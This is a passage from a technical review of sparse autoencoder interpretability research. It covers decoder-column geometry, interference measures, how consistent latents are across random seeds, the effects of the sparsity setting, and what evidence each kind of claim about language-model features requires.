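| L⁴ loss | 1.0002 | 8.04 |
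| Untrained | 1.0049 | 6.24 |

For the L⁴ networks, the leverage bound would be about 20, more than twice the exact value. In the L² networks, the worst feature is readable on its own but not when a second feature may also be active. Borobia and colleagues attribute this to differences in column length, since a very short column can lie inside the region formed by averages of the others.

L⁴ training beat random columns by 1.80 active features at d = 200 and 1.60 at d = 400. Every network received the same 50,000 training steps, so the larger networks may have been undertrained. Doubling the number of features at d = 200 lowered the L⁴ frontier from 8.04 to 5.62.

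Low leverage also did not reliably identify the hardest feature in the trained networks. At d = 400, the feature with the lowest κ_i typically ranked 131st lowest of 800 by leverage. In untrained networks, it always had the lowest leverage. If released dictionaries behave like the trained networks, testing only the lowest-leverage column will usually miss the feature that fails first.

These networks provide little evidence about language models. They perform one artificial task with at most 400 hidden units, and the columns belong to the networks themselves, not to SAEs trained on them. SAEs also minimise squared error, but in reconstructing activations, and rescaling removes any differences in column length before measurement. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that squared error ruins an SAE's geometry or that L⁴ training would improve it.

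### Worst cases and typical tokens

The collision frontier allows only strengths of 0 and 1, but real latents fire at many strengths, and allowing weaker activations makes reading harder. If active features can have any strength between α and 1, the bound becomes 1 + α√((F − 1)h_i/(1 − h_i)), provided h_i/(1 − h_i) is at most 1/α². For even leverage in the Qwen3-1.7B shape and α = 1/2, reading is certain to fail once 25 features are active, instead of 48. As α approaches zero, no feature stays readable, because a barely active feature is indistinguishable from an inactive one.

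The frontier is also a worst case over every combination of features, including combinations that never occur in text, and typical combinations are much easier to read. In a random dictionary of the Qwen3-1.7B shape, with 50 randomly chosen features active at strength 1 and each feature read with its own column, the interference in each reading has a standard deviation of about √(50/2,048) = 0.16. Perfect reading is impossible at this sparsity, but applying a threshold of 0.6 to each reading would be nearly perfect, with about two false alarms per token across all 32,768 features and about one missed active feature every four tokens.

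The threshold strongly affects how many features can be active at once and still be read correctly. Borobia and colleagues tested random dictionaries with d = 256 and F = 65,536, and counted a trial as a success only if every feature was classified correctly. At least 95% of trials succeeded with up to one active feature at a threshold of 0.4, two at 0.5 and four at 0.6.

A nonlinear method may still identify a feature that no linear rule can read. In the three-column example, no linear rule detects feature 3 when up to two features can be active. But the seven possible combinations all give different activations, so searching through them would always find the right one.

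*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for SAEs whose decoder columns have only a few non-zero entries. If every small set of columns covers enough different coordinates and no column concentrates too heavily on a few of them, each noiseless activation matches only one sufficiently sparse combination of columns. Under a stronger condition, orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects one column at a time and refits after each choice, finds that combination. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Mendoza-Smith does not claim that the trained SAEs meet them.

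Although low leverage implies an early failure, evenly distributed leverage doesn't imply a late one. The repeated basis has perfectly even leverage, but κ_i is 1 for every feature, so no feature is readable even when it is the only one active.

No one has shown that the failure threshold predicts anything SAE users care about. Borobia and colleagues did not compare it with reconstruction quality, attribution accuracy or steering results, and they say this is the question they would most like others to study.

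### Weighting overlap by which features fire together

A more realistic measure would give little weight to combinations that rarely occur. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between latents i and j as

I_ij = ρ_ij × π_ij × M_ij,

where ρ_ij is the cosine of their decoder columns, π_ij is the share of tokens on which both fire, and M_ij is the average product of their activations on those tokens. For equal M_ij, a pair with a cosine of 0.5 that fires together on one token in 1,000 has the same effective interference as a pair with a cosine of 0.05 that fires together on one token in 100.

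The definition of I_ij comes from the squared length of the SAE's reconstruction, excluding the decoder bias. The average squared length is the sum of each latent's own contribution plus I_ij for every ordered pair of different latents. Positive values are called "constructive" because they lengthen the reconstruction, and negative values are called "destructive" because they shorten it. Neither word means that the overlap improves or harms reconstruction accuracy.

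Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and a sparsity of 40. In their most constrained version, each encoder row equals its decoder column and the encoder has no bias. During training, the squared cosines across the whole dictionary rose, while squared effective interference fell from its peak. Someone who measured only the decoder would have concluded that interference was increasing.

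Their explanation is that training separates the decoder columns of latents that fire together. They prove that, to first order, a small gradient step in the constrained SAE cannot increase the squared cosine between the columns of two active latents. Training does not directly push apart pairs that never fire together in this way. The proof covers one example and a step that leaves the same latents active, so it supports the explanation but does not show that this mechanism dominates in full training.

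The pattern changed when the encoder had its own weights. Decoder columns of latents that often fired strongly together tended to have positive cosines, but the encoder row of one latent was nearly perpendicular to the decoder column of the other, so there was less cross-talk than the decoder cosines alone would suggest. Constructive and destructive terms together were roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length, and their net effect was about 15–25%.

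This version is more relevant to released dictionaries such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which have separate encoders. It also fits the finding by Li and colleagues that latents firing in the same passages have similar columns. Such overlap may be useful. Costa and Tolooshams describe work by Prieto and colleagues (2026) on toy models with correlated features, in which the pattern of interference came to reflect the structure of the data. Correlated features could overlap constructively, and training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, increased this overlap.

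Effective interference is zero for two latents that never fire together, even though a linear readout can confuse them. Suppose two such latents, i and j, have decoder columns with a cosine of 0.6. When j fires at strength 1, reading i with its own column gives 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 produces a false positive. Effective interference also changes if one latent splits into several, so Costa and Tolooshams caution against treating it as a measure of how well an SAE represents the underlying concepts.

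Totaling effective interference takes little compute once someone has run the SAE, because 40 active latents form only 780 pairs per token. Estimating it for individual pairs takes far more text. If all 16,384 latents fired equally often and independently, any given pair would fire together only about once in 170,000 tokens.

One can test linear reading directly, without pairwise estimates, by subtracting the decoder bias from the SAE's reconstruction at each token, applying the chosen readout at unit gain, and comparing each reading with the latent's actual activation. The differences are the cross-talk from combinations of latents that occur in real text, including the false alarms that effective interference misses.

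## How far a released dictionary is evidence about the model

Most people who measure a decoder want to learn about the language model, not the SAE. Borobia and colleagues, for example, attribute the uneven leverages of released dictionaries to the content the model represents. Getting from a decoder's geometry to the model's own features requires assuming that:

- another SAE trained on the same activations would give the same result;
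- the result does not depend on training choices such as the sparsity or the activation function;
- the decoder columns match the features the model uses;
- a list of feature directions leaves out nothing important about how the model arranges them.

The SmolLM2 control described earlier supports the weaker conclusion that training a language model changes the geometry of the SAEs fitted to it. It does not test these four assumptions.

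### Matching latents across random seeds

An SAE's random seed determines its initial weights. Two SAEs with different seeds list their latents in unrelated orders, so anyone comparing them has to pair up the latents first. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this in four steps:

1. Compute the cosine between every decoder column of one SAE and every decoder column of the other.
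2. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine.
3. Repeat both steps with the encoder rows.
4. Count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

The SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order, so only the seed differed. The table compares the results with those in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), for which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each latent reappeared.

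| TopK SAEs | Latents | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131K | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | Two seeds share 30% of latents |
| Pythia-160m, sixth MLP | 32K | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | Two seeds share 42% of latents |
| GPT-2, layer 7 residual stream | 16K | Nearest decoder column, cosine at least 0.7 | The average latent reappears in about 75% of other seeds |

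The figures are not directly comparable, because the models, widths and matching rules all differ. The choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching seems to matter little. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share with either, and in the GPT-2 experiment the two rules agreed on about 98% of the latents that either one matched. Nearest-neighbour matching also needs less memory for wide dictionaries. The full table of cosines for two 131K dictionaries takes 69 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, but a program can find nearest neighbours one block at a time.

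The cosine cut-off for counting two decoder columns as a match matters more. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B, a cosine of 0.7 is about 45 standard deviations from the mean of zero for random directions, so chance would practically never produce a match. But two columns with that cosine are still about 46° apart, and each accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length.

Two latents can match at a cosine threshold of 0.7 even when one has absorbed another feature. Suppose one SAE has a latent for "France" alone, and the other has the latent from the earlier example that combines "France" and "country name" equally. Their decoder cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71, just above the threshold. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives the general formula as 1/√(1 + c²), where c is the relative amount of the absorbed feature.

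A lower cut-off would probably raise the shares considerably. When the encoder and decoder pairings gave a latent the same partner, the average cosine was 0.72, so many of those pairs must lie close to the cut-off. A report should state the cut-off next to the percentage.

Earlier studies reported closer agreement between seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes SAE training as robust to the seed, based on two seeds. According to Paulo and Belrose, previous work on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in both seeds, but with smaller SAEs that used ReLU. Their own ReLU SAEs also agreed more across seeds than their TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. On Pythia-160m, widening the dictionary or raising k reduced the agreement, and longer training increased it.

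Most public collections offer only one SAE per setting, so users can't measure this instability themselves. The Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Similar columns in two Gemma Scope dictionaries could therefore partly reflect a shared starting point, especially since Korznikov and colleagues found that most columns moved little early in training.

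### Statistics can be stable when columns are not

R_geom does not depend on the order of the columns, so it could be much more reproducible than the columns themselves. For example, rotating the three vectors at 120° from earlier sections by 60° gives three new vectors, each with a cosine of 0.5 with two of the old vectors and −1 with the third, so no new vector reaches 0.7 with any old one. Yet both sets span the same plane, and both have an R_geom of 1 and a mean-square cosine of 1/4.

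In a more realistic example, two independently drawn sets of random columns with d = 768 and F = 4,084 have almost no matching columns, but their R_geom values are nearly identical.

The rotated vectors also show why matching should take account of sign. Opposite columns are not duplicates, but the absolute cosines used in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) would count the two sets as a perfect match.

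None of these studies reports R_geom for several seeds of the same SAE. Two related statistics are available:

- **Effective rank**, which estimates how many dimensions a set of columns occupies. Across their 96 seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues found values of 80–81% of d for the stable latents, which reappear in at least 95% of the other seeds. For the unstable latents, which reappear in at most 5%, it was 59–65%. The second range is more informative here, because those columns change from seed to seed.
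- **Mean absolute cosine** between decoder columns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, plot this for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with a band of one standard deviation, but do not give the variation between seeds as numbers.

The R_geom values of the ten dictionaries for the randomly initialised SmolLM2 span only 0.0027. If their seeds differed, that range includes the effect of the seed, which hints that the effect is small. Dictionaries for trained models may vary more.

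The SAEs that Paulo and Belrose released include nine seeds for Pythia-160m with 32,768 latents. These have the same shape as the middle dictionary in the width series that Borobia and colleagues measured. Computing R_geom takes seconds for each, and the spread across seeds would directly test whether the differences in that series, which are at most 0.0075, are larger than seed noise. The gap of 0.184 between two layers of Qwen3-8B is much less likely to be noise.

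### Whether unstable latents matter

One defence of SAEs is that unstable latents, those that fail to reappear, have little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing latents from the SAE's reconstruction and feeding the result back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the unstable latents' lower firing rate (0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents). Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

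Automatically written explanations of the unstable latents also tend to describe surface patterns. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. But other unstable latents have clear meanings, such as one Paulo and Belrose found that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 on a test where guessing would score 0.5, but the latent's alignment with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A convincing explanation is therefore not evidence that another training run would produce the same latent.

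Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that the unstable columns of different seeds lie in much the same subspace, which each SAE divides up differently. The rotated vectors above are a small example of this. Two baselines are important when judging the claim:

- Small sets of columns have a lower effective rank even if they are random. By the participation ratio, a similar measure, 2,000 random columns occupy about 72% of 768 dimensions and 10,000 occupy about 93%.
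- Any subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains, on average, 60% of a random column's squared length. Overlap between seeds has to be well above that to be meaningful.

Better training can make columns more consistent between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled columns from several seeds, removed near copies, and initialised a new SAE with the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief tuning, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, and attributes some of the usual instability to the encoder and decoder being free to move independently.

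Consistency alone does not show that the columns are right. Archetypal SAEs tie their columns to points derived from the data, and *Aligned Training* attributes their apparent stability to a shared initialisation. In the extreme case, two SAEs with the same frozen random decoder agree on every column even though neither has learned any of them.

### How the wrong L0 mixes features

An SAE can learn the same decoder columns from every seed and still be wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, f₀, tends to be active with each of the other four.

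An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. Another SAE started at the correct solution but had its L0 set to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of f₀. When the correlations were negative, they took on a negative amount of f₀ instead.

Mixing improves the reconstruction because the SAE no longer has enough active latents to represent every feature separately. If f₁ is active, f₀ probably is too, so adding some of f₀ to the column for f₁ reduces the average error. In a larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity is therefore not evidence of more accurate features.

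Mixing also changes the geometry. Suppose the columns for f₁ and f₂ each include 0.3 of f₀. The true features are perpendicular, but the columns have a cosine of 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08. This is four times the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, and it comes entirely from the sparsity setting.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a suitable L0 for real models by measuring the inner products of the decoder columns with ordinary activations. Most latents should be inactive on any one token, so a column that tracks a single feature should usually have an inner product near zero. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, these inner products rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also detected known concepts best near that L0. The estimate for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250, but most open SAEs have an L0 below 100.

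This estimate is approximate. The artificial features were all perpendicular and fewer than the dimensions, so the experiments did not involve superposition. When true features overlap, the dictionary with the smallest cosines may not be the correct one. There may also be no single correct L0 for all latents, since at an L0 of 750 some latents in Gemma appeared to become cleaner while others mixed more features.

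Decoder directions in released dictionaries may overlap partly because the dictionaries' L0 is too low. The layer-12 Gemma Scope dictionary whose co-firing latents Li and colleagues studied had an average L0 of 41. Gemma Scope includes dictionaries with several L0 values for each site and width, all trained with the same seed, so anyone can check how much the cosines and R_geom depend on sparsity, without training a new SAE or collecting activations.

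### The geometry each encoder assumes

The activation function also affects which features an SAE can find. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows this by describing the set of inputs on which a latent can fire.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates exceeds a threshold, so the activations that make it fire all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. No flat boundary can separate a cluster from other clusters that surround it.

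In a TopK SAE whose encoder has no bias, doubling the activation doubles every latent's value and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the selected latents depend only on the activation's direction. Hindupur and colleagues describe this as an assumption that each concept occupies its own range of angles. TopK also gives every input the same number of latents, although some concepts need more dimensions than others.

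The team confirmed these weaknesses on artificial clusters, where ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did poorly on concepts without a flat boundary and TopK SAEs poorly reconstructed concepts with more than k dimensions. They found similar problems in a small language model trained on formal languages and in an image model. Their design, SpaDE, which measures distances to learned points and allows the number of active latents to vary, did better. However, these tests do not measure how much the assumptions distort the large dictionaries in public collections.

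Comparisons between collections should still take the training method into account. A difference between Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope could come from training one with JumpReLU and the other with TopK, rather than from the models. Llama Scope belongs with the TopK collections here, because its team trained the decoder with TopK and changed the activation function only afterward.

### Testing recovery when the true features are known

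With artificial data, researchers can check directly whether columns match the true features. The best-known result, from the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues described earlier, is that SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Those figures exclude TopK SAEs, which recovered 43%.

An SAE can reconstruct its inputs well while missing most of the features, because a minority of the features account for most of the activity. The most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 300,000, with the probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 7–9% of features therefore account for 50–59% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. The features that the SAEs recovered were mostly common ones.

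Korznikov and colleagues argue that features should be even harder to recover from real activations, because their artificial features were independent of one another. But their experiment was unusually hard in another way, because on average 20 features were active in only 100 dimensions. If each feature is read with its own column, the interference has a standard deviation of about √(20/100) = 0.45 for features of strength 1, compared with 0.16 in a Qwen3-1.7B dictionary with 50 active latents. The recovery rate for a language model could therefore be higher or lower than 9%.

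The experiment shows that explained variance is not enough to validate a dictionary, since all four SAE types scored about 71%. TopK's success here is not a reason to trust TopK dictionaries more, because on real activations, SAEs with frozen random parts remained competitive with fully trained ones for TopK as well as the other types.

### Structure that superposition does not explain

In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Mendel argues that we wouldn't understand the activation space even if an SAE found every feature correctly. Mendel tests understanding by asking whether someone could build an equivalent space from our explanation alone.

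Under a simple version of superposition, we would give that person a list of features in plain words and explain that each activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. How the directions were arranged would not matter as long as they were nearly perpendicular. At most, we would add which features tend to occur together. Mendel thinks a space built from this description would lack important information, because the arrangement has structure of its own. For instance, the directions for the days of the week lie around a circle in order. Two-dimensional maps of feature directions also show rich patterns, and feature splitting produces related latents with related directions.

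The decoder matrix specifies every feature's position, but Mendel does not accept it as an explanation, since it is as hard to understand as the model's weights.

The statistics in the previous sections have the same limitation. If seven unit vectors are spaced equally around a circle and labelled in order with the days of the week, every leverage is 2/7 and R_geom is 1. Shuffling the labels doesn't change these values, the eigenvalues or the full set of cosines. To detect the order, we have to know what each latent represents and check, for example, whether Monday's nearest neighbours are Sunday and Tuesday.

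Patterns in the data could explain the features' positions. Bhalla and colleagues cite work by Karkada and colleagues (2026) in which the curved arrangements of concepts reflect symmetries in the statistics of text. If this is generally true, information about which features occur together might explain many of the positions, and the superposition hypothesis would need to be extended rather than replaced. Mendel considers both extension and replacement possible, as well as a third outcome in which each arrangement needs its own explanation.

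### Curved sets of concepts

If a model represents dates or colours on a curved surface, matching single decoder columns to single features may be the wrong goal. Bhalla and colleagues first checked that such surfaces affect what a model does. In Llama-3.1-8B, they gradually moved the activation from one day's average to another's, and the probabilities of related words changed smoothly. Because they used averages of activations, the result is evidence about the surface but not about any decoder column.

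They then asked when an SAE could represent a surface cleanly, meaning that the same k latents reconstruct every point on a surface that lies in a k-dimensional subspace. They proved that an idealised decoder does this if k of its columns span the subspace, reconstruction error is low and the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. A single pair of nearly opposite dense latents raises coherence above this limit, so the guarantee does not apply to dictionaries that contain such a pair. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so these dictionaries might still represent the circle cleanly.

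All five types of SAE that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama spread each surface over many more latents than it has dimensions, which makes the decoder a poor guide to which latents belong together. The team had more success with an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that estimates how strongly the firing of one latent promotes or suppresses the firing of another. With it they found known groups, such as temperature and colour, and a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing.

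Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts could also explain seed instability, because there are many equally good ways to divide up a surface. This fits the evidence that unstable columns share a subspace. However, the unstable latents in GPT-2 often respond to punctuation and word fragments rather than continuous quantities such as years, so curved concepts may cause only part of the instability.

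### Why width is not a count of features

Researchers choose the number of latents in an SAE before training, so having 32,768 latents is not evidence that the SAE found 32,768 features. An SAE trained at the same width on a randomly initialised model would also have 32,768 decoder columns.

The nine Pythia-160m SAEs show that the number of latents in a dictionary is weak evidence about the model. On average, about 35% of the latents in each SAE had no match in any of the other eight, which gives about 103,000 latents that appear only once. The remaining 65% of any one dictionary adds at least another 21,000 distinct latents, so the nine SAEs together contain at least about 124,000, almost four times the width of a single SAE.

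This total is not a count of features either, because some of the unmatched latents may be different mixtures of the same features or different sections of the same curved surface. Paulo and Belrose also found that the unmatched share fell slowly as they added seeds, and that the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. More seeds would therefore keep increasing the total.

Choosing the correct width wouldn't solve the problem. In the artificial experiment above, the SAEs had exactly as many latents as true features, and three of the four types still recovered fewer than one in ten of those features. Dead latents and splitting add to the mismatch in real dictionaries.

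### What evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The columns have less even leverage than random columns | One decoder and a matched control | The claim concerns only the matrix |
| The dictionary contains near copies or opposite pairs | One decoder | Cosines identify them directly |
| No linear rule can always detect some feature once a stated number are active | One decoder | The leverage bound proves it for features that are either off or at strength 1 |
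| Another SAE would learn this column | Several seeds | Many columns do not reappear |
| Widening the dictionary changes R_geom slightly | Several seeds at each width | Nobody has published the variation in R_geom between seeds |
| The overlap comes from the model and not from the sparsity setting | Several seeds, each at several L0 values | A low L0 can make perpendicular features overlap |
| A latent represents a particular concept | Activations | The decoder does not show when a latent fires |
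| Overlap causes mistakes on ordinary text | Activations | Overlapping latents may rarely fire together |
| Several latents cover one curved concept | Activations | Decoder cosines can fail to group them |
| The model uses a feature direction to produce its output | Interventions on the model | A latent can track a concept that the model does not use |
| The model uses the circular order of the days | Interventions on the model | The order could be present without affecting the output |
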